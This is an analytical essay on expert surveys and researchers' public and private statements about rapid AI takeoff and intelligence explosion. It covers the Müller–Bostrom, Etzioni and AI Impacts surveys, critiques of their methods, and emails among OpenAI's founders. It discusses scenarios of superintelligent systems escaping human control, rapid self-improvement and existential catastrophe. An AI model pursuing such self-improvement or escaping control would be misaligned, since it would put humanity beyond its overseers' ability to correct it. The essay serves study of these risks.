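Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff for years, but most AI researchers never joined in. Surveyors asked researchers about a rapid takeoff at least four times between 2012 and 2023, and each time the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would go from human level to far beyond it within two years. The first survey came before AlphaGo and the others after it. But the surveyors questioned different kinds of people and defined human-level AI differently, so researchers' views may have changed even though the median stayed the same.

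### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the first of the four surveys. Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013, before DeepMind published its Atari results. Under their definition of HLMI, which Bostrom later repeated in his book, a machine only had to do most jobs as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point and within thirty years.

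| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
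| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

Attendees of the AGI conferences, who believed that the field should return to its original aim of building general intelligence, were the most likely to reply and supplied 42% of the answers. According to the survey's abstract, experts "expect" superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, but the median estimate among the most-cited researchers was a 50% chance. Only 29 of those researchers replied, so their median is rough.

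The mean for the two-year question was 19%, almost twice the median, because a minority of respondents thought a rapid takeoff quite likely. The AGI attendees gave an average 24% chance that HLMI would end in an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most-cited researchers.

Müller and Bostrom also cite a much older poll. In 1973, long before any machine played Go well, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

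### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom's surveys gave the wrong impression of the field. In March 2016, the month of the Seoul match, he had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) send one question to 193 of its Fellows, members honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. They were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

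AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next ten years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under a subtitle saying that few of "the people who should really know" believe AI is a threat to humanity. More than nine in ten Fellows had put superintelligence over 25 years away or ruled it out. Etzioni considered anything that distant "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he concluded that the Fellows did not see superintelligence as a threat.

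Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, who had co-written the 2014 op-ed with Hawking, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni's reasoning counted him as evidence that experts were not worried, although he was one of the best known for worrying. Bostrom would have fitted the same category, since he had written that the dates in his own surveys were probably too early. Dafoe and Russell added that by this logic people should ignore any harm from climate change more than 25 years away.

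Dafoe and Russell were right about the inference. The poll is good evidence that these Fellows rejected the second of the four claims set out earlier, that human-level AI is near, but it is not evidence for or against the first. It also doesn't measure belief in a rapid takeoff, because a Fellow who expected human-level AI in forty years and superintelligence a week later would have ticked the same box as one who expected superintelligence to take another century.

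Their own evidence was a little weaker than they made it sound. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. There were 29 replies, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. By then Dafoe was also helping to run the survey described next.

Etzioni answered on 2 November and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that all three wanted data to settle the matter and thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not address the objection that his poll contained no question about danger.

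### The 2016 survey and its "about 40%"

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, rather than sampling from the AGI conferences. They wrote to all 1,634 they could contact, and 352 replied (21%). The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, starting seven weeks after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

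To keep the survey short, the surveyors gave each person a random selection of questions. Three questions concerned an intelligence explosion, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives their full wording. One asked respondents how likely an argument close to Good's was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and that within five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and 2023.

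| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |

Scott Alexander summarised the 2016 column on Slate Star Codex by saying that about 40% of AI researchers thought the argument more likely right than wrong. He got there by splitting the middle group in half:

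12% + 17% + (21% ÷ 2) = 39.5%

This assumes that half of the people who answered "about even" leaned towards yes. The true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them did, to 50%, if all of them did. AI Impacts included the whole "about even" group when it reported that 51% thought the argument at least about as likely as not. Someone who wanted to play the result down could add the same group to those who thought the argument unlikely, and report that 71% thought it no better than even. Alexander mentioned at the end of his post that Katja Grace, the lead author, was his girlfriend.

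The second question asked how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after HLMI. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The third question asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and the median answers were 10% within two years and 50% within thirty. A quarter of respondents put the two-year chance of such machines at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

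Even the 10% may overstate belief in superintelligence. The question explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that was only as good as a human accountant would qualify if it did the work for a thousandth of the price. A respondent who expected computing costs to keep falling could give a high estimate without expecting machines to become more intelligent than people.

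Alexander was puzzled that so many researchers accepted the argument for an explosion while so few expected one. He wondered whether some did not know what "intelligence explosion" meant, but that phrase does not appear in the question. There are simpler explanations. The argument is only that the loop *could* speed up progress, and it is about technology in general. Its time frame is five years instead of two, starting when AI does nearly all research, which might happen before or after AI beats humans at everything else. A researcher could therefore call the argument correct and still give superintelligence a 10% chance within two years.

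Alexander also tried to estimate how many researchers held all three worrying beliefs. About 50% gave at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, about 40% accepted the explosion argument, and 70% thought the problem in Russell's argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous was at least moderately important. Multiplying the three gives 14%. This is valid only if the beliefs are independent, and Alexander said he lacked the individual answers needed to check. The first belief is also weak, because someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within a decade thinks it probably won't arrive by then.

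### The question about Go

The 2016 questionnaire asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. The median forecast for "Go (same training as human)" was 17.6 years, or about 2034. This task limited the AI to the same training as a human, so the forecast doesn't by itself show that the researchers had missed AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol that March or were bad at forecasting.

In the full question, respondents had to estimate when AI would beat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". The question included estimates that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee about 50,000 in his life. A program would therefore have to match AlphaGo's success with one two-thousandth of its practice. AlphaGo Zero was far from meeting this condition in 2017, since it played 4.9 million games in its first three days, 98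 times Lee's total.

Forty-two people answered this question. Even after AlphaGo's win, these researchers thought that learning as efficiently as a person was more than a decade and a half away. They considered this much harder than winning at other games with unlimited practice, for which the median forecasts were three years for Angry Birds, under four for the World Series of Poker and six for StarCraft II. Their answers bear on the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics over whether AlphaGo's speed would carry over to tasks in which experience is slow or expensive to collect.

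### The 2022 and 2023 repeats

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions of people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. It contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses (17%), according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In October 2023 it surveyed researchers again, adding four publication venues and offering each participant $50, and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%).

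The 2023 survey is a much weaker measure of belief in rapid takeoff than it may seem. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that each participant answered only one of the three questions about an intelligence explosion. Only 299 people rated the argument for an intelligence explosion, 298 answered the question about technological progress, and 282 answered the one about superintelligence.

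| Median chance after HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Much faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Because people favor round numbers, a median can stay at 10% while many answers around it shift. The ratings of the explosion argument help check for such shifts. Counting each answer as the midpoint of its range, so that "likely" is 70%, gives an average of 43% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023. The share who called the argument likely or quite likely rose from 29% to 33% and then fell back to 29%. With 299 answers, chance alone could move such a share by about five points either way.

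Researchers did change their forecasts of when HLMI would arrive, but mostly after 2022. The combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey, though DeepMind and OpenAI had produced AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar in between. Fourteen months later, in the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 2023 survey followed an eventful year that included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely signed letters about AI's dangers. If any system persuaded researchers that human-level AI was closer, it was more likely a chatbot than a game player.

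Researchers also came to take the risks more seriously. Russell argues that a highly capable machine may pursue its stated goal at the expense of everything its makers forgot to mention. The share of respondents who thought this argument identified at least a moderately important problem rose from 70% in 2016 to 82% in 2022 and 86% in 2023. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from just under half in 2016 to about 70% in both later surveys. Much of the field therefore grew more concerned that advanced AI may be dangerous without becoming more inclined to expect a rapid takeoff.

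In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The mean rose from 9% to 14%, then fell back to 9%. The median estimate for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys.

### What researchers thought of other people's fears

The surveyors also asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research. In 2022, 59% of researchers said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Grace and colleagues report that the figure was 55% in 2023. Most of the field also wanted more safety research, so some of these respondents must have thought that the risk was real but that the public feared it for bad reasons.

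In 2016, 74 people described what they considered the most important misunderstandings about AI, and AI Impacts sorted their answers. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away general AI is, ten that people overrate current systems in some other way, and seven that fiction influences people too much. Five mentioned the expectation of sudden or surprising events, and another five mentioned poor reporting. The sample is small, and the question did not ask what caused the misunderstandings. Still, researchers who criticized press coverage to journalists may have made the press seem a bigger part of the problem than most of their colleagues thought it was.

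### Surveys and interviews since 2023

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people on the reasons behind their views. Severin Field had emailed 1,090 people, of whom 10% responded. Most of those emailed were authors from the NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS). The others included about 100 doctoral students, around 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge that Field also belonged to.

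Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, none of which concerned the speed of takeoff. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought such risks were "generally overstated", and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Some who agreed that researchers should be concerned must also have agreed with one of the other two statements. These answers are consistent if they think the danger is real but exaggerated.

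Field found that the people least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. He suggested that better explanations would help. They may, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so a single survey can't show whether learning these ideas made people more worried.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers largely agreed that AI would go from assisting researchers to developing AI on its own, but disagreed about what would happen after that. The academics were more sceptical of explosive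 growth than the people at the leading laboratories.

Twenty out of 25 interviewees is a much higher share than any survey would suggest, but the interviewers asked a different question. A researcher can call something an urgent risk while thinking it has a one-in-ten chance of happening. The interviewers also chose prominent people, many of whom worked where automation had gone furthest. The subject has become more respectable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as co-authors, though that doesn't show how common their concern is.

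### Whether belief in rapid takeoff moved after the games

A simple comparison of surveys suggests that the game-playing systems did not make researchers expect a faster takeoff. The median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI was 10% in 2012–13, before any of those systems, and still 10% in 2016, just after the Seoul match.

But the 2012–13 sample included many AGI enthusiasts. The mainstream researchers surveyed in 2016 were more like the 100 most-cited authors, whose median estimate was 5%. By that comparison, the median estimate for rapid takeoff doubled to 10%. However, the most-cited authors were much more senior than the 2016 conference authors, and only 29 of them replied, so a few different answers could have raised their median to 10%.

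The change of definition makes the two-year figures even harder to compare. A machine that meets the 2016 definition beats people at every task, so it is closer to superintelligence than one that does most jobs as well as a typical person. That should have raised the figure even if nobody had changed their mind. But the 2012–13 question required machines to surpass people greatly in *most* professions, while the 2016 question required them to be vastly better at *all* of them, which should have lowered it. The option of being "vastly cheaper" would have raised it again, and the net effect of these differences is unknown.

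Comparisons between surveys from 2016 on are more reliable because the questions stayed nearly the same. They cover the period from AlphaGo Zero onward and show no clear change in the answers. But the respondents changed, because machine learning grew enormously and many researchers who published in 2021 had been students or outside the field when AlphaGo played Lee. Longtime researchers could have become more worried while calmer newcomers kept the median where it was, or the reverse. The best way to check is to survey the same people twice. AI Impacts contacted earlier respondents again in 2022 for this purpose, but the figures above compare each year's separate sample.

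In 2019, the year of OpenAI Five's and AlphaStar's best results, Baobao Zhang and others, including Dafoe, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the same two conferences. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance, compared with 5% in the surveys before and after. Zhang's team had changed the wording of many questions, so the drop may mean little, but it gives no sign that the game results had alarmed researchers.

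### Who did not answer

Between 59% and 90% of the people invited to these surveys did not reply. If their opinions differed from those of the people who did, the results could be badly wrong. In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the explosion argument likely or quite likely to be correct, but the response rate was only 21%. The share among everyone invited could therefore be as low as 6%, if no non-respondent agreed, or as high as 85%, if they all did. The true share is surely far from both extremes, but finding out how far it is from 29% would require more evidence about the non-respondents.

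The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. He told them that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even writing such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". Their invitation to the most-cited researchers had also said that Bostrom would use the results in a book called *Superintelligence*, which may have put off people who shared Dreyfus's view. To check whether such people were underrepresented, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and the two who were among the most-cited researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than their group's average. Müller and Bostrom therefore found no evidence that sceptics were underrepresented, though they admitted that three people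 were too few to settle the question. They also compared only the dates for HLMI, not the answers about takeoff.

Grace and colleagues tried to prevent nonresponse bias in their 2016 survey by offering a reward and leaving the survey's content out of the invitation. They later compared public information about the respondents and 399 people who had not replied. They described the differences as small, although respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 and 11.1 for the others. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when people expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so these differences probably had little effect on those forecasts.

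People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents to the 2023 survey as among non-respondents. The survey may have understated belief in explosive growth, since the laboratory researchers interviewed in 2025 took it more seriously than academics did.

Another concern is that people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer surveys about it. Grace and colleagues reply that only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the figure excludes everyone who chose the next answer down, "a lot". In 2016, 8% chose "a great deal" and another 31% chose "a lot".

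### How the wording changed the answers

Researchers gave very different forecasts when surveys asked nearly the same question in different ways. In 2016, one group estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. But the first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 45 years, and the second group's after 122. In 2023 the gap was still about 70 years.

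The form of the question also affected the answers. In 2023, the surveyors asked some people for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their answers put that date 17 years away. They asked others for the chance that it would exist by certain years, and those answers reached 50% after 34 years. In 2022, the median chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar was 5%, but the median chance that it would do so because people could not control it was 10%, even though the first outcome includes the second. Different people had answered the two questions, so random variation may explain some of the discrepancy.

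The surveyors found most of these effects themselves by randomly assigning different wordings. To account for the form of the question, they averaged the results from the two versions, but they reported tasks and occupations separately. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ so much. They accept that such effects suggest even the averages are "not an accurate guide".

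They did not run the same test on the takeoff questions, which all asked for the chance of something happening within a fixed number of years. For HLMI, questions in that form produced later dates than questions that asked for a number of years. If the same is true for takeoff, researchers asked how many years would separate HLMI from superintelligence might have described a faster takeoff than the 10% suggests.

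### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Researchers can know how to build a neural network without knowing what neural networks will do in 2050. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, found in a long study of political forecasts that experts did worse than crude extrapolation from past trends. Müller and Bostrom observed that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made, and said they aimed more to "gauge the perception" of the field than to obtain sound predictions.

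Grace and colleagues defended surveying AI researchers in 2018. They wrote that single breakthroughs are hard to foresee, but that progress in many technologies has been remarkably regular over longer periods, and that the average of many guesses usually beats one person's guess. They were more cautious in the later paper, which pointed to signs that the survey respondents are not accurate forecasters and recommended combining surveys with trends, economic models and the judgments of professional forecasters. Professional forecasters can disagree sharply with AI specialists. In a 2022 study cited in the paper, specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%.

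Regular trends and averaging people's answers help less in predicting takeoff than with most forecasting questions. A rapid takeoff would by definition break the trend, and averaging cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones.

The researchers surveyed for the 2018 paper expected AI to master many of the listed tasks within ten years, so those forecasts can be tested. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the surveys, 15 had later forecast dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, so researchers had come to see their earlier dates as too optimistic. But they were much too pessimistic about mathematics. In 2016, their median forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 33.8 years, or about 2050. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the comparable Olympiad for school students in 2025. The takeoff forecasts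 cannot be tested yet, because they concern what happens after HLMI exists.

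## What individual researchers said in public and in private

Surveys report an anonymous researcher's estimate, such as 10%, but not the reasons for it. During the same years, some researchers signed open letters, sat on panels or explained their views in interviews. A lawsuit later revealed what OpenAI's founders had written to one another while their staff were building the Dota 2 player.

### The 2009 panel and the 2015 open letter

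In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, asked a group of prominent researchers to look into public fears about AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. They corresponded for several months and met in California in February 2009.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that discussed these fears suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and drawing attention to shorter-term problems, though some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better. The report gives no argument for its scepticism, but it mentions that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. That was a fair reason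 to doubt that the danger was close, but a weak basis for reassuring the public, since the panel had not clearly defined an intelligence explosion.

The mood had changed about five years later, according to slides by the other co-chair, Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the panel had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Now "a good fraction" of researchers thought progress was accelerating dramatically. He attributed this mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear, but also to deep learning, far more computing power and data, and commercial investment. The only game-playing system he mentioned was IBM's *Jeopardy!* computer, as an example of what engineering teams could do.

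In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and then released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter called for more research on making AI reliable and useful to society, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't mention superintelligence or takeoff. Its examples of progress are speech recognition, image classification, driverless vehicles, translation, walking robots and question answering. None of them involves games, although DeepMind had published its first Atari results more than a year earlier.

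More than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by 11 January, including DeepMind's three founders, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge risk centre that Hawking advised. The signatories came to include Musk, Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, but also Etzioni and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and was sceptical of the warnings. At least eight members of the 2009 panel signed. Someone who rejected all four claims set out earlier could still have signed because they wanted driverless cars to work properly.

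Some news outlets exaggerated the concern in the letter. CIO ran a calm headline, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, but the line beneath it referred to concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". The BBC's headline said experts had pledged to rein in AI research, although the letter had asked for more of it. Reporters had some basis for mentioning control, because a longer document attached to the letter discussed superintelligent systems escaping human control, along with many less dramatic subjects.

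### Two statements after AlphaGo

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Horvitz had founded, published its first report in September 2016. Peter Stone, another member of the 2009 panel, chaired the group that wrote it. The group found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They cited AlphaGo as a success for reinforcement learning and expected specialised systems for transport, health care and other fields by 2030. The word "imminent" limits the finding to the second claim, that human-level AI is near.

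In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers to Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had met, to agree on a list of principles for AI. The institute adopted 23, each supported by at least 90% of the participants who voted. One principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since experts don't agree on them. Another calls for strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. The 2009 panel, by contrast, had wanted to reassure people about an intelligence explosion. This difference doesn't show how far the whole field had moved, because the participants in 2017 were chosen by an institute devoted to the risks of advanced technology.

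At the same meeting, Max Tegmark asked a panel of nine how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. Musk thought it could take only days once a machine matched the most inventive human, which would be a rapid takeoff. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said it depended on the design, and that a system that had to be trained and gain experience, like those his company was building, might need a few years or even a decade. His estimate is on the border between rapid and slow takeoff, and it relies on the point critics had made about AlphaGo, that experience takes time to collect outside a game.

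### Researchers who thought the fear premature

Andrew Ng compared dangerous AI to overpopulation on Mars, which implies that the problem is remote and that working on it now would be pointless. Conn describes him as a researcher who worried about jobs but not about human extinction.

LeCun argued against rapid takeoff in a February 2015 interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He said that growth that looks exponential is usually the first part of an S-shaped curve, which later levels off. In terms of Bostrom's equation, he expected recalcitrance to catch up with effort. Growth in any physical process probably does level off, but AI's could do so far above human ability. His argument therefore applies more to how far a takeoff can go than to how fast it can pass the human level.

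LeCun also rejected the fourth claim, that games are evidence about general AI. In March 2016 he responded to excitement over AlphaGo by comparing intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, by which people and animals learn how the world works from observation. Reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo had used to improve, was only the cherry on top. He wrote that researchers knew how to do reinforcement learning but not this kind of unsupervised learning.

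Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. In a 2017 essay, he explained why people overrate programs that win games. When a person plays Go very well, observers can safely assume that the person knows what a game is and could cope with a small rule change, but they wrongly assume the same of a program. OpenAI's experience with Dota 2 supports Brooks, since the researchers had to modify their program by hand when the game changed.

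Etzioni mainly disputed the first claim, that advanced AI may be dangerous. In late 2014 he argued that critics were confusing intelligence with autonomy, and that a calculator does not start doing sums for its own purposes. AlphaGo fits his description, because its only objective was to win at Go. But developers can add autonomy, and they have commercial reasons to do so.

### Concern without a date

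In December 2014, a month after Brooks's article, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI used the World Economic Forum article mentioned earlier to try to correct what he saw as two misunderstandings. The first was that people worried about AI must think human-level AI is near. He and Bostrom both expected it later than most AI scientists did, but they wanted research to start because making such systems safe might take several decades, as dealing with climate change does. The second was that machines would have to become malicious to be dangerous. Muehlhauser argued that a capable system could wipe people out as a side effect of using every available resource to reach its goal.

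This second point weakens Brooks's article, which was about malevolence. The first answers half of Ng's argument, leaving his claim that early work would be useless. Muehlhauser conceded that early work might prove unnecessary, because the problem might look easier after a few decades of research, or governments might solve it together, as they had with ozone-damaging chemicals.

Russell held a similar view and explained what AlphaGo added to it. After the Seoul match, he told Conn that nothing in its design was radically new. Researchers had spent decades developing tree search, neural networks and learning by trial and error. Many had assumed that these methods would fail at Go. Human players break the board into local fights and then work out how the fights affect one another, and these researchers expected that a program would need to learn to do the same.

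Russell had hoped for that result because an AI would also have to divide problems into parts in the real world. AlphaGo won without such a method, which was evidence that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought". The win was also a small disappointment to him, because Go hadn't required the ability he wanted to see. He added that he was glad the score hadn't been 5–0.

### The builders of the game players

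In June 2011, when DeepMind was less than a year old and almost unknown, its co-founder Shane Legg gave unusually direct answers to questions about risk that a LessWrong member had been sending AI researchers. Legg put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

Legg was less certain about takeoff. He expected that the people who understood the first human-level system would scale it up well beyond human ability before it began to improve itself. After that, he thought, self-improvement might be very fast, or it might be impossible because each gain in intelligence could require far more computing power than the last.

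The questioner also asked what milestone would show that human-level AI was about five years away. Legg said "we'll be getting close" when a machine can learn a very wide range of games from the screen image and transfer its understanding from one game to another. So one of the people behind the Atari player had accepted a version of the fourth claim before the program existed. But DeepMind's results met only the first half of his test, because a network trained on one Atari game could not play another well.

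Hassabis accepted that the long-term danger was worth studying, and signed the 2015 letter. Around the time of the Seoul match, he told interviewers that human-level AI was still decades away. But he presented games as steps towards more general methods, as he had to the Oxford audience in the AlphaGo documentary. In public, he and Legg both expressed long-term concern and confidence in games as a research path, and neither argued that beating Lee Sedol made a rapid takeoff more likely.

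### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission. The case and OpenAI's blog posts made many of the founders' messages public, and a LessWrong post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, collects them. The main correspondents besides Musk were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on AlphaGo at Google before joining OpenAI. Shivon Zilis acted as a go-between for Musk.

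| Date | Sender and recipient | Occasion | What the message said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Brockman | A critic had objected to publishing AI research | A "hard takeoff" would be a reason to share less |
| 19 February 2016 | Musk to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman | Research plans | The chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% in two to three years |
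| 22 February 2016 | Musk to Brockman | Salaries for new staff | DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" |
| 12 June 2017 | Sutskever to Brockman and Musk | Progress report | Self-play was "a key path to AGI" |
| 11 August 2017 | Musk to the other founders | Night of the Dota 2 win | "This is the triggering event" |
| 20 September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman to Musk and Altman | Dispute over control of the company | Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so could Musk |
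| 31 January 2018 | Brockman to Musk | Plan for raising money | Dota and AlphaGo had "validated" self-play |
| 23 April 2018 | Zilis to Musk | Summary of a talk with Altman | Gains at Dota had staff worrying that AGI was nearer |

OpenAI's founders were discussing rapid takeoff in January 2016, before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, though Sutskever may already have known about its win over Fan Hui. Somebody had sent Musk an essay by Scott Alexander that criticised OpenAI's plan to publish its research. Sutskever explained the essay's argument that if takeoff is sudden and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps any unscrupulous group with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but that openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied, "Yup."

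Sutskever's argument begins with "if", so it shows that he took a rapid takeoff seriously but not how likely he thought one was. In March, Brockman and Musk agreed to tell a fact-checker at Wired that OpenAI was giving its research away for now but might later hold back something dangerous. This answer was consistent with the private emails but left out the takeoff argument and the benefit to recruitment.

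Musk and Sutskever disagreed in private about whether human-level AI was near. Sutskever answered Musk's February 2016 estimate by saying that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that the field was doing "pretty badly with language". He wrote this three weeks after the announcement of AlphaGo, which he had helped to build. Neither man mentioned AlphaGo in the exchange, though the announcement may well have been on both their minds.

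### Who would control AGI

The fear that a single person or company would control AGI is not among the four claims, but it comes up often in the private messages. Altman raised it in his first email to Musk on the subject, in May 2015. He doubted that anyone could stop the development of AI, and thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk wrote of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

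A machine that obeyed its owner perfectly would not ease the fear that someone could use AGI to become a dictator, and might make it worse. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman applied this concern to Musk himself, writing that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to adopt a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk ended the negotiations within minutes.

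In public he expressed the concern more politely. In April 2016, when a New York Times writer asked for his reaction to Mark Zuckerberg's criticism, he prepared a reply saying that no one company or person should control AI. To show that the technology could go wrong, he cited a Microsoft chatbot that had quickly turned offensive. He did not use AlphaGo as an example, though it had beaten Lee Sedol six weeks earlier.

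### Games as private evidence

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders were telling one another that games were relevant to when AGI would arrive. Sutskever gave the fullest argument in his June report. An agent that learns by playing copies of itself always faces an opponent of its own strength. To win, it has to improve, and then its opponent is stronger too. He concluded that the "solution" is to become more and more intelligent "without bound", and that simple rules can produce very complex behaviour this way.

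The argument explains why self-play works so well, but it doesn't adequately support the step from skill at a game to intelligence. A chess program that plays itself forever gets better at chess. It would become generally intelligent only if winning required general intelligence, so the argument depends on finding an environment complex enough for that. In July, Sutskever himself listed unsolved problems, including how a system could use what it had learned about one thing to learn another.

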